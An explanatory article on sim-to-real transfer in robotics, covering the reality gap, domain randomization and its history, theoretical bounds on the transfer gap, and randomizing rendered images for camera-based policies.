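# Environment diversity, domain randomization and sim-to-real transfer

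## What is the reality gap, and what does randomizing a simulator mean?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical robot. The controller usually does worse on the real robot because no simulation matches the world exactly. Roboticists call this mismatch the reality gap. Domain randomization is one of the main remedies. It means randomly varying the simulator's settings during training, such as an object's weight, the table's slipperiness and the scene's appearance, so that the controller has to cope with many versions of the world. Environment diversity is the broader name for this idea and also covers variation in the tasks.

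### Learning by trial in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move. At each step, it takes their positions and speeds, part by part, along with the latest motor command, and applies the laws of mechanics to compute the positions and speeds a few thousandths of a second later. General-purpose physics engines such as MuJoCo do this for almost any robot, provided the user supplies properties such as shapes, masses and friction coefficients.

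One experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck across a table to a random target. Each attempt, called an episode, lasts about four simulated seconds. The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Roughly twenty-five times a second, it receives 52 numbers describing the arm and the puck and returns a target angle for each of the arm's seven joints. After every action, the agent receives a reward of 0 if the puck lies within 7 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. Reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy over many episodes to increase the total reward. The policy here is a neural network that begins with random weights and is given no demonstrations of pushing. The algorithm shifts those weights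 towards actions that led to more reward.

The formal model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each next state, a reward function $r(s, a)$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The return is the sum of discounted rewards over an episode. With $\gamma = 1$, the puck's return is minus the number of time steps it spends off target, so an episode in which it arrives after 60 steps and stays there has a return of −60. If the sensors measure only part of the state, or measure it with noise, the problem is a partially observable MDP, as it is for every real robot.

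Training in simulation is useful mostly because it saves time. Peng and colleagues trained their policy on about 100 million actions, which took some eight hours to simulate on a cluster of 100 processor cores. At a twenty-fifth of a second per action, one real arm would need about 46 days of continuous operation, and someone would have to reset the puck a million times. An untrained policy also moves erratically, which is harmless in simulation but can badly damage a real robot or injure people nearby. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) add in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that simulated experiments can be repeated more exactly than physical ones, and that current simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

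### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap, which people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated decision problem and the real one. The performance gap of a particular policy $\pi$ is $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, the absolute difference between its expected returns in simulation and in reality. A simulator can be inaccurate in many ways without hurting a policy that does not depend on the inaccurate parts. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary.

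A learning algorithm tends to exploit a simulator's errors, because it searches for whatever raises the reward in simulation, whether that is a genuine skill or a flaw in the physics. Errors can make a policy fail even when it doesn't exploit them. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of underestimated friction, where the policy learns motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Errors also compound, since each action changes the situation in which the robot must choose the next one.

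Aljalbout and colleagues sort the sources of the gap into four categories. The largest is dynamics, which includes contact, a notoriously hard thing to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and two surfaces can stick, slip and separate in quick succession. To save computing time, simulators use points of contact and simplified friction laws instead, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on a real robot. Dynamics also covers effects that simulators leave out. Few model the battery, for example, although its voltage drops under load and weakens the motors. Simulators often omit wear and heat too.

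Actuation and control also contribute to the gap. Most simulated motors instantly deliver force in exact proportion to the command. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and the manufacturer's firmware often filters the command in ways the buyer cannot inspect. As a result, the robot moves late or jerks, especially at high speed.

The reality gap also includes differences in perception and sensing. Simple renderers omit lens flare and the distortion that a rolling shutter produces when the camera moves. Real depth cameras leave holes at the edges of objects, and their errors vary with distance and surface. Many simulators only add Gaussian noise with a fixed variance.

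The remaining differences come from system design, meaning choices about the setup around the robot. Messages get lost between computers. A safety system halts the arm at a virtual wall that the simulator lacks. The reset between episodes can also differ, because a program can set an object's position and velocity exactly, which a laboratory assistant cannot do.

A newer classification, in *Physical AI* (2026), keeps the dynamics and observation gaps and adds two that concern the training set-up more than the physics. A distribution gap arises when the robot meets objects, starting positions or tasks that training never covered. An objective gap arises when the simulator counts an episode as a success but the physical outcome is a failure. Closing the objective gap requires rewriting the success test and relabeling the data, and training with more friction settings would not fix it. Because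 the gaps can need different fixes, it helps to identify which one is present before changing anything.

### The randomization objective

Call the simulator's adjustable settings $\xi$. In the puck experiment $\xi$ contains the puck's mass, its friction, the height of the table and much else. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes $\xi$ at a best guess. Domain randomization replaces the guess with a probability distribution $p(\xi)$ and looks for the policy with the highest average return over that distribution. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, slightly simplified, the quantity to maximize is

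$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t) \;\right]\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. At step $t$, the arm and puck are in state $s_t$, the policy picks the joint targets $a_t$, and the reward $r$ is 0 or −1 depending on where the puck is. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode's $T = 100$ steps, with discount $\gamma$. The trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in one episode, and the inner average $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is over everything left to chance within a single world, such as where the puck starts. The outer average is over all the worlds that $p(\xi)$ can produce, such as one with a light puck on a slick table or one with a heavy puck that drags. The set of those worlds is the distribution's support. Training changes only $\theta$, the weights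 of the policy network, and the same $\theta$ is used in every world.

Researchers estimate these averages by sampling rather than computing them exactly. At the start of each episode, Peng and colleagues' program drew values for 95 parameters, including a puck mass between 0.1 and 0.4 kilograms and a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 5. It kept most of them fixed until the episode ended, but changed the sensor noise and the delay between actions at every step. The policy never received the drawn values as input.

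An example with invented numbers shows the effect of averaging. Suppose half the draws give a light puck and half a heavy one. A policy that makes one well-timed shove, which always works on the light puck but never on the heavy one, succeeds half the time overall. A policy that nudges, looks and nudges again might succeed in 80% of episodes with either puck, so it scores higher on the objective. But a high average can hide complete failure in some worlds. A policy that always succeeds in nine tenths of the worlds and always fails in the rest scores 90%, higher than one that succeeds 85% of the time everywhere, yet it would fail on the real puck if that puck matched the remaining tenth. The objective doesn't measure performance on a two-kilogram puck at all, because the simulator never draws that mass.

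The real puck weighed about 0.2 kilograms, well within the range, and Peng and colleagues otherwise did little to calibrate the simulator. A network without memory, trained without randomization, failed all 10 trials on the real arm. The same kind of network trained with randomization succeeded in about two thirds of 12 trials, and one with a memory of past states and actions succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. The samples are small, but an increase from zero to two thirds is unlikely to be due to chance.

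Peng and colleagues then retrained the memory policy with individual quantities held constant in training. The results give a rough idea of which sources of the gap mattered for this robot. Success on the real robot fell from 89% to 64% with constant masses for the arm's links, 48% with constant puck friction, 29% with a constant delay between actions, and 25% with noiseless sensors. Each variant had only 12 to 27 trials, so the exact order is unreliable, but timing and sensing seem to have mattered at least as much on this arm as friction, the more obvious concern.

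The formula leaves the engineer to decide which parameters to randomize, how often to draw new values, and how widely to vary them. Some parameters are irrelevant, such as the mass of an idealized rolling ball, while others are decisive, such as the length of a pendulum that the robot must balance. Engineers usually draw values once per episode, although Muratore and colleagues remark that this practice lacks a rigorous theoretical justification. They offer a practical reason for it. If the cubes in a stack changed size at every time step, they would lose contact or cut into one another, and the simulator would produce movement with no physical cause. Variation smaller than the sensors' precision achieves nothing, and too much variation stops the policy from learning.

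Randomization is one of four broad responses to the gap, and most working systems combine several.

- Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, for instance by system identification, which means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match.
- They can randomize the simulator, so that the policy works across the whole range of plausible errors.
- They can build a policy that adapts during use, inferring from its recent experience what kind of world it is in.
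- They can bring data from the physical robot into training.

The general approach in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey is to shrink the reality gap as far as possible, then train for what remains. Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that more accurate simulation alone will not bridge the gap.

### Before deep learning

According to a review by Muratore and colleagues, the idea of domain randomization was already in use in evolutionary robotics in the 1990s, before the deep-learning boom to which many people date it. Researchers in that field evolved robot controllers by testing a population of small neural networks, copying the best with random changes, and repeating the cycle for hundreds or thousands of generations. This was very slow on real hardware. One group needed 65 hours to evolve a controller that steered a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot under six centimetres across, without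 collisions.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) quoted this warning and tested it. The researchers evolved controllers for a Khepera robot on two tasks, avoiding obstacles and seeking light. They used simulators with no noise, with the noise level they had measured on the robot, and with double that level, and ran evolution five times for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored from 0 to 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation. Controllers evolved with the measured noise level gave the closest match on both tasks, averaging 8 and 7.8, compared with 5.4 to 6.8 for the other noise levels. The ranking is suggestive at most, because the researchers scored the matches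 subjectively and each average covers only five runs.

Evolution can exploit noise that is always present in a simulator, just as it can exploit the simulator's other features. In that experiment, a light-seeking controller evolved in the double-noise simulator came to depend on the noise. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both light sensors read just below the level needed to drive the wheels, and only the exaggerated noise pushed them above it at the same time. On the real robot, which had less noise, the controller jittered from side to side and occasionally backed into the wall.

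*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) therefore proposes changing the simulator from trial to trial, as well as adding noise within each trial. The builder models the few interactions between robot and world that the task needs. Everything else in the simulator varies so much between trials that no controller can score reliably by depending on it. The modelled interactions also vary, but only a little, so that controllers learn to tolerate modelling errors.

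Jakobi's maze experiment shows how crude the simulator can be. A Khepera robot had to drive down a corridor, notice a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction. When the virtual robot reached the end of the corridor, the program moved it to the middle of a second corridor, facing the wall. This put a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening, so Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall arbitrary: sometimes high, sometimes low, sometimes random. The evolved controller solved the real maze in all 60 trials. In a harder test, a camera-guided robot had to approach a triangle and not a square under flickering lamps. It succeeded in 98 of 100 trials with one arrangement of the shapes and 97 of 100 with the other. Evolving that controller took about 12 hours of computing,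 while the same trials on the real robot would have taken more than three years.

Jakobi wrote that it does not matter how inaccurate a simulation is, provided it follows his method, and he warned that reliable controllers never evolve if the necessary variation grows too large. The review by Muratore and colleagues quotes the claim without the condition. It also calls the 1995 Khepera work arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. That is generous, since Jakobi and colleagues list several earlier attempts with mixed results, and *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* cites a 1990 study of simulator noise.

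The revival came in 2016 and 2017, when deep reinforcement learning needed more practice than physical robots could supply. Sadeghi and Levine flew a real quadrotor with a controller trained only on synthetic images, and Tobin and colleagues did something similar for locating objects. Antonova and colleagues randomized friction and delay to teach a Baxter robot to pivot an object in its gripper, and the puck experiment followed later in 2017. Muratore and colleagues consider the recent methods new because they directly change the simulator's own parameters. Jakobi's maze experiment makes that distinction less clear, because he already varied the wheels' speed error and the infrared sensors' response curve on every trial. The recent methods differ more clearly in scale. Jakobi's maze controllers had about ten neurons each, and he varied a few quantities by hand, while Peng and colleagues randomly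 drew values for 95 to train a network with layers of 128 units.

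## Why can training on many inaccurate simulators work in the real world?

Peng and colleagues trained a puck-pushing policy without an accurate simulation of the real table, yet the policy worked on that table. People give three explanations for results like this and often conflate them.

The simplest explanation is that the range of simulators covers real conditions. If an engineer draws mass, friction and delay from wide enough ranges, some of the simulated worlds will be close to the real one, and the real robot is then another sample from the distribution the policy was trained on. On this account, no single simulator has to be accurate, but transfer should fail when the real values lie outside the ranges.

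Jakobi argued that a feature of the simulator is useless as a cue if it varies at random, so training favours policies that depend on whatever stays constant. His controllers could therefore turn correctly at a real junction that his simulator didn't model.

The remaining explanation is implicit identification, which requires a policy with memory. Such a policy can push the puck, observe how far it slid, and push harder next time if the puck dragged. It can learn to do this without being programmed to estimate friction, because training reinforces any use of past observations that raises the return. OpenAI later saw what seemed to be the same behavior in its robot hand and called it emergent meta-learning.

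Invariance can help only with features the task doesn't need, while identification helps with features it does need, provided they affect the robot's recent experience. Coverage applies to both kinds, but it doesn't guarantee that any one policy can do well in all the covered worlds.

### A motor that may be wired backwards

Suppose a robot's motor is equally likely to be wired normally or in reverse. At each of the 100 steps in an episode, a lamp shows which way the arm should swing, and swinging that way earns a reward of 1. The arm then springs back to the centre, so the next observation gives no clue to the wiring.

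A policy without memory sends the command that would be right under normal wiring with some probability $q$. Its expected score is $100q$ if the wiring is normal and $100(1-q)$ if it is reversed. The average of the two is 50 whatever $q$ is, and a larger network or longer training wouldn't change that. Choosing commands by coin flip scores about 50 in either world, while always assuming normal wiring scores 100 in one and 0 in the other.

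A policy with memory can guess on the first step, record which way the arm went, and then keep or reverse its commands accordingly. It gets the remaining 99 steps right, so it scores at least 99, and 99.5 on average.

Coverage is perfect in this example, since both worlds occur in training and the real robot matches one of them, yet the memoryless policy still loses half the reward. Invariance to the wiring doesn't help either, because the task depends on the wiring. But invariance to colour can matter in a slightly different version. Suppose the simulator draws reversed motors a shade darker, but real reversed motors are the same colour as the others. A policy could then infer the wiring from the colour, score a perfect 100 in simulation, and fail on the real robot. Randomizing the colour removes this shortcut, so the policy can score well only by testing the motor.

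### The latent MDP and the size of the gap

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory. They model the simulator as a set of $M$ Markov decision processes that share states, actions, rewards and an episode length of $H$ steps, but differ in their transition probabilities. At the start of each episode, the program draws one of these worlds at random and doesn't tell the agent which. This is a latent MDP. They assume that the real world, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is one of the set, and define the sim-to-real gap of a policy $\pi$ as

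$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in the real world, and $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the expected total reward there of the best policy that could be designed with exact knowledge of the real world. Chen and colleagues' gap differs from Aljalbout and colleagues' performance gap. A policy that is equally bad in simulation and in reality has a performance gap of zero, but its gap in Chen and colleagues' sense can be large.

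For the motor, a fully informed policy earns 100, so the coin flip has a gap of 50 and the memory policy has a gap of 0.5. With $H$ steps instead of 100, the coin flip's gap is $H/2$ and the memory policy's is still 0.5. Each step earns at most 1, so no gap can exceed $H$. If the gap grows more slowly than $H$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues ask when that happens.

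Their theorems concern an idealized policy, $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, which has memory and achieves the highest possible average return over the $M$ worlds, all equally likely. The bounds also involve the diameter $D$, an upper limit on the expected number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from any state to any other in any of the worlds. The bounds below leave out constant factors.

| Set of simulated worlds | Gap |
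|---|---|
| $M$ worlds, any two distinguishable | at most $D M^3 \log(MH)\, \log^2(SMH/\delta)\, /\, \delta^4$ |
| $M$ worlds, no such condition | at most $D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$ |
| $M$ worlds, hardest case, any policy | at least $\sqrt{DMH}$ |
| Infinitely many worlds, smooth near the real one | at most $D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H\mathcal{N})}\,/\,\nu_\epsilon + L\epsilon$ |

In the distinguishable case, any two worlds must have at least one state and action after which their next-state probabilities differ by a total of at least $\delta$. For the two wirings this difference is 2, the largest possible. ($S$ is the number of states.) When the worlds are distinguishable, the gap grows only with powers of $\log H$, and $\log H$ only doubles when $H$ rises from 100 steps to 10,000. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) later tightened the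 bound so that it grows with $\log H$ instead of its cube.

Without the condition, two worlds may be so similar that the agent can't tell them apart before the episode ends, but then confusing them adds little to its loss. The total loss grows roughly with $\sqrt{H}$, so in an episode four times as long, the agent loses about twice as much in total and half as much per step. For any policy, even one with memory, there is some set of $M$ worlds in which it loses at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$. This lower bound matches the upper bound in $H$ up to a logarithm, so the growth with $H$ can't be improved much, but the two bounds differ widely in how they depend on $M$ and $D$.

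These results concern very long episodes. With 100 worlds, a diameter of 10 and an assumed value of 1 for the omitted constant, the bound for worlds that may be indistinguishable exceeds $H$, and so guarantees nothing, until $H$ reaches about 2.6 billion steps. At the puck robot's 25 actions per second, that is more than three years of pushing, while a real puck episode had 100 steps. The theorem explains how randomization can succeed in principle, but nobody could have used it to predict that Peng and colleagues' robot would succeed.

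Friction is continuous, so in practice there are infinitely many worlds and the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that $\pi_{\text{DR}}$'s return changes gradually, at a rate of at most $L$, between worlds close to the real one. They divide the bound by $\nu_\epsilon$, the probability of drawing a world within $\epsilon$ of reality, and add $L\epsilon$ for the remaining mismatch. The terms $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how rich the class of simulators is, or roughly how many times an agent can be surprised before its predictions settle.

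Dividing by $\nu_\epsilon$ makes the guarantee much weaker when $\nu_\epsilon$ is small. Suppose six parameters matter, and each must fall within a window one tenth as wide as its range. Only one draw in a million lands near reality. Doubling all six ranges cuts that probability by another factor of 64. Wider ranges are more likely to include the real values, but they weaken the guarantee. Engineers face the same trade-off when they choose ranges.

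### Why a good average limits the damage in one world

Domain randomization optimizes an average over many simulators, but the real robot runs in only one environment, so it isn't obvious why any guarantee should hold. Chen and colleagues prove one by comparing the domain-randomized policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ with a simpler policy (Lemma 1), which lets them avoid working out what $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ does.

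Suppose some policy $\hat\pi$ has a gap of at most $C$ in every one of the $M$ worlds. Its average gap is then also at most $C$. The best achievable return in each world is a fixed number, so the policy with the highest average return is also the one with the smallest average gap. That policy is $\pi_{\text{DR}}$, and its average gap must therefore be at most $C$ too:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{Gap}_i(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \le C$$

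The $M$ gaps add up to at most $MC$. None of them can be negative, because no policy can do better in a world than the best policy for that world. So even if the real world accounts for the entire sum, the gap there is at most $MC$.

With ten worlds and $C = 5$, the randomized policy might be perfect in nine worlds and lose 50 in the tenth, which could be the real one. The factor $M$ appears because training optimizes an average in which the real world counts no more than any other.

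We still need a $\hat\pi$ that does well in every world. When the worlds are distinguishable, $\hat\pi$ runs experiments to eliminate candidates. In each round, it picks two candidate worlds, travels to the state where their predictions differ most, tries the action that separates them many times, and discards the candidate that fits the results less well. After at most $M-1$ rounds, one candidate is left, and $\hat\pi$ follows the best policy for that world. Travelling is slow because the quickest route depends on which world $\hat\pi$ is in, so it tries each world's route in turn for $2D$ steps. About $M$ rounds with up to $M$ routes each give a loss proportional to $DM^2$, and Lemma 1 multiplies this by $M$, which gives the $M^3$.

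When worlds may be nearly identical, $\hat\pi$ acts optimistically, as if it were in the remaining candidate with the highest predicted reward per step. It drops that candidate once the predictions are off by more than chance would explain. If the candidate is wrong but the policy still receives the predicted reward, it loses nothing. This policy loses at most about $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying by $M$ again gives the bound in the table.

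The printed proof for infinitely many worlds seems to need one more assumption. It compares the policy's return in every world with the best return in the real world. That difference can be negative, so the step from a sum to a single term is no longer valid. Assuming that the best achievable return also changes smoothly near the real world would fix the proof.

### Where the assumptions break

The most doubtful assumption is that the real world belongs to the simulated set. No setting of the friction coefficient can reproduce an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as battery sag. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for an episode of $H$ steps, moving to a real world outside the set adds at most $4H^2\Delta$ to the gap. Here $\Delta$ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the real next-state probabilities and the average ones used in training (measured as total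 variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1). For an episode of 100 steps, the bound reaches 100, the largest loss possible, once $\Delta$ is 0.0025. It grows this quickly because a worst-case bound has to allow for small errors compounding over the episode. Transfer often works despite a mismatch of this kind, so something else must explain it. The obvious candidate is invariance, since a policy that makes no use of a badly modelled contact is unaffected by errors in the model of it.

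The bounds also require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample that amounts to a row of $M$ doors. In each world, one door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the others never give any reward. The agent chooses once, before it has learned anything, so it is wrong with probability $1 - 1/M$ and its expected loss grows in proportion to $H$. The motor example has the same problem if a wrong first swing snaps the arm, because memory is useless after that and the expected total falls back to 50.

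Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing a pendulum upright by driving a cart back and forth. Their first version, trained without randomization or noise, worked in simulation. On the real cart, it flipped the motor voltage between nearly −10 and +10 volts within a twentieth of a second, and a plastic wheel broke in under two seconds. Their later version used randomization, with ranges that widened during training, and a filter that smoothed the voltage. It succeeded in all their experiments, but they consider the filter critical for protecting the equipment, so the success wasn't due to randomization alone.

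Smoothness also matters, because the training distribution can include a world but give it too little weight. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in every world, while a risky action gives 1 in one world and less than 0.25 in all the others. With 100 steps, their construction uses 405 worlds. Trying the risky action once loses more than 0.25 in each of 404 worlds, or more than 101 in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining world. The policy with the best average reward therefore never tries it. If the real world is the one where the risky action is better, the robot gets half the reward it could have, even though its training included a perfect simulation of that world.

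Finally, $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ is the best possible policy for the latent MDP, and no one knows how close a trained neural network comes to it. Lemma 1 extends to a network whose average return falls short of the optimum by $\eta$, and the same argument then gives a gap of at most $M(C + \eta)$. But this bound also multiplies the shortfall by $M$, and if the trained network loses a fixed amount of return on every step, the bound again grows in proportion to $H$.

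### A case with continuous control and no memory

Xu and Tran write that every bound they know of on the gap under domain randomization needs at least a finite set of actions, whereas most robots take continuous commands. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, had already analysed one continuous case. They studied the linear quadratic regulator, a standard test problem in control theory. The state $X_t$ and the command $U_t$ are lists of real numbers that evolve as

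$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + B U_t + W_t$$

where $W_t$ is random noise and the matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown. The controller sets $U_t = K X_t$ for a fixed matrix $K$, and its cost is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on large states and large commands. It has no memory, so it can't identify anything while it runs. Everything it gains from randomization has to come from coverage.

The engineer first runs $N$ experiments on the real system with random commands, estimates $A$ and $B$ by least squares, and constructs a confidence region around the estimate that very probably contains the true values. Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways of using this information. Certainty equivalence designs $K$ for the best estimate as if it were exact. Robust control chooses the $K$ with the smallest worst-case shortfall over the region. Domain randomization samples systems uniformly from the region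 and chooses the $K$ with the lowest average cost.

With plenty of data, the excess cost of randomization over the best possible controller shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Lambda F^{-1}\right)$$

where $\Lambda$ measures how sharply errors in each parameter raise the cost, and $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how much an experiment reveals about each parameter. Certainty equivalence has the same leading term, and earlier work had shown that no method can beat it asymptotically. Randomizing therefore costs nothing in the long run beyond a constant factor, provided that the ranges narrow as data accumulate.

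The bound for robust control replaces the trace with the number of parameters times the norm of the same matrix, which in effect counts every parameter as if it contributed as much as the worst one. If one of 18 parameters contributes 10 to the trace and the others contribute 1 each, the trace is 27, and the figure for robust control is 180. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that robust control really is this much less efficient, but they haven't proved it.

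With little data the order changes, because each guarantee holds only above some minimum number of experiments, and robust control's minimum can be far lower than the others'. One of their examples shows why caution helps. A one-dimensional system multiplies its state by 1.05 at every step unless the controller intervenes. An engineer who estimates 1.01 and trusts it will, under their cost function, choose $U_t = -0.0424\,X_t$. The true system then multiplies its state by about 1.008 at every step, so the state still grows without bound. Robust control would account for every plausible value, including 1.05, and apply a stronger correction.

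Randomization should share this advantage. An unstable system has infinite cost, so if $K$ failed to stabilize any appreciable share of the sampled systems, its average cost would also be infinite. The simulations support this. Over 500 random repetitions on a system with three state variables, randomization and robust control both achieved stability with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. With more experiments, randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. It also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce.

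However, the proof establishes less than the simulations suggest. The theorem for randomization requires more data than the one for certainty equivalence. Fujinami and colleagues couldn't rule out that a controller with good average performance over a wide region does very badly close to the true system. The factor $M$ in Lemma 1 comes from the same weakness. They also assume that the real system is linear, so their result doesn't show how well randomization works when the simulator lacks some of the real physics.

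### Fitting the distribution to recorded data

Robots are rarely linear, but engineers often have recordings of the real machine. Offline domain randomization uses them to choose the distribution before training begins. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues analyse, the recordings consist of transitions, each one a state $s$, an action $a$ and the next state $s'$. The method looks for the normal distribution $p$ over simulator parameters $\xi$ under which those transitions were most likely:

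$$\max_{p}\; \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[P_\xi(s' \mid s, a)\right]$$

The inner average is the probability that a randomly drawn simulator would have produced a given recorded transition. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, as recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution approaches the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. Their basic theorem proves convergence in probability, meaning that the chance of an error above any fixed size falls to zero. Under a further smoothness condition, they prove almost sure convergence, meaning that the estimate converges to the true parameters with probability 1.

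Fitting the distribution fixes the weakest part of the averaging argument. If the fitted distribution gives the real world weight $w$, the gap there is at most $C/w$, by the same reasoning as Lemma 1. With uniform randomization over 100 worlds, $w = 1/100$ and the bound is $100C$. If the fitted distribution puts half its weight on the real world, the bound is $2C$.

The theorems require informative data. Friction can't be estimated from recordings of a puck that never moves, however many there are. The estimate then converges to the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well, and these may require quite different policies. If the real world lies outside the simulator's class, the method still converges to whatever predicts the recorded transitions best, which may not produce the best policy. Fickinger and colleagues also give no formula for how many recordings an engineer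 would need to bring the gap below a chosen level.

### Do trained policies really identify their world?

In theory, some problems require memory, but this doesn't show that memory is why actual robots work. In the puck experiment, randomization alone lifted the memoryless network from complete failure to moderate success. That network had no way to identify the puck or the arm, so the improvement must have come from coverage and invariance. The recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did better still, as expected if it was identifying the puck and the arm. But there were so few trials that, even if the two networks were equally good, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

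Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, made the identification step explicit. They trained a small network to turn a batch of recent transitions into a short list of numbers, called the context, and gave the context to the policy along with the present state. They compared three ways to train that network:

- to reproduce the simulator's true parameters, such as mass and friction
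- to help another network predict the next state
- to improve the policy's own training objective directly

The experiments used a standard simulated control problem and a real Franka Emika Panda arm pushing a box to a target. With the same amount of training experience, policies with a context outperformed a policy without one in every setting, though the best way to train the context network differed between tasks. Adaptation modules in walking robots use a similar design.

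The policy without a context saw only the present state. The experiment therefore shows that information from the recent past helps, but not that an explicit estimate is better than an ordinary recurrent network that can learn its own.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) looked more directly at what recurrent networks learn. A Bayes-optimal agent keeps a probability for every world it might be in, updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, and takes the action with the best expected return. The ideal policy $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ is such an agent, with the randomization distribution as its starting beliefs. The researchers trained recurrent networks on families of simple prediction and gambling tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal behaviour exactly. The trained networks behaved almost identically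 to the optimal agents, and their internal states corresponded closely enough that one system could approximately simulate the other. This is the best evidence of the three that training on random worlds can teach an agent to infer which world it is in. But the tasks were far simpler than moving a puck, and no one can compute the optimal agent for a robot with dozens of randomized parameters, so the same comparison isn't possible there.

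## How does randomizing images prepare a robot for real cameras?

Peng and colleagues' policy received the puck's position as a set of numbers. A robot that has to find the puck in a camera image must also cope with the difference between rendered and real tables, which affects almost every pixel. A policy trained on a single rendering may depend on the exact shade of the simulated wood, and then it fails on a real table regardless of friction or delay. Randomizing the images applies Jakobi's argument about invariance to vision. If the table is purple in one image and chequered in the next, the policy has to use shapes and positions instead of colour or pattern.

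### What can vary and what has to stay fixed

Engineers usually vary the colours and textures of surfaces, the lights, the background, and the camera's position and angle. They also scatter distractors (irrelevant objects) around the scene and sometimes add noise to the pixels. In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue from causal inference that none of this has to look realistic. A simulated table can have a texture that no real table has, provided that textures also vary in the real world and that changing them doesn't affect the rewards or the dynamics. In their example of a harmful change, a robot must reach a red target and the program recolours the target, so the image no longer matches the reward.

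Changing the table height also changes the correct action, because the gripper has to stop sooner above a higher table. The simulator can still vary the height, but it must recalculate the movement each time so that every image stays paired with the correct action. This variation teaches the policy to locate the table in the image instead of memorizing how far to descend.

### Why averaging makes a network ignore colour

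Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, put the idea in probabilistic form. An image $o(x, e)$ depends on relevant factors $x$, such as the cube's position, and on irrelevant factors $e$, such as texture and lighting. The simulator draws $x$ and $e$ independently. The network $f$ sees only the image and has to output a label $y$, which might be the cube's position or the right motor command. Training minimizes the average loss over everything the simulator can draw:

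$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x, e}\left[\;\ell\big(f(o(x,e)),\, y\big)\;\right]$$

The effect is easiest to see when $\ell$ is the squared error. Hold $x$ fixed, suppose that $y$ doesn't depend on $e$, and write $\bar f(x)$ for the network's average output over all the textures and lights. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_e\left[\big(f(o(x,e)) - y\big)^2\right] = \big(\bar f(x) - y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_e\left[f(o(x,e))\right]$$

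The last term, the variance, penalizes the network for letting the decoration influence its output. Suppose the cube is 30 centimetres away, and the network outputs 28 on dark tables and 32 on light ones, which are equally common. Its average output is right, but its mean squared error is 4, whereas a network that outputs 30 on both has an error of 0. If the simulator showed only dark tables, the variance would be zero however the network used colour, so training would not discourage the network from using it.

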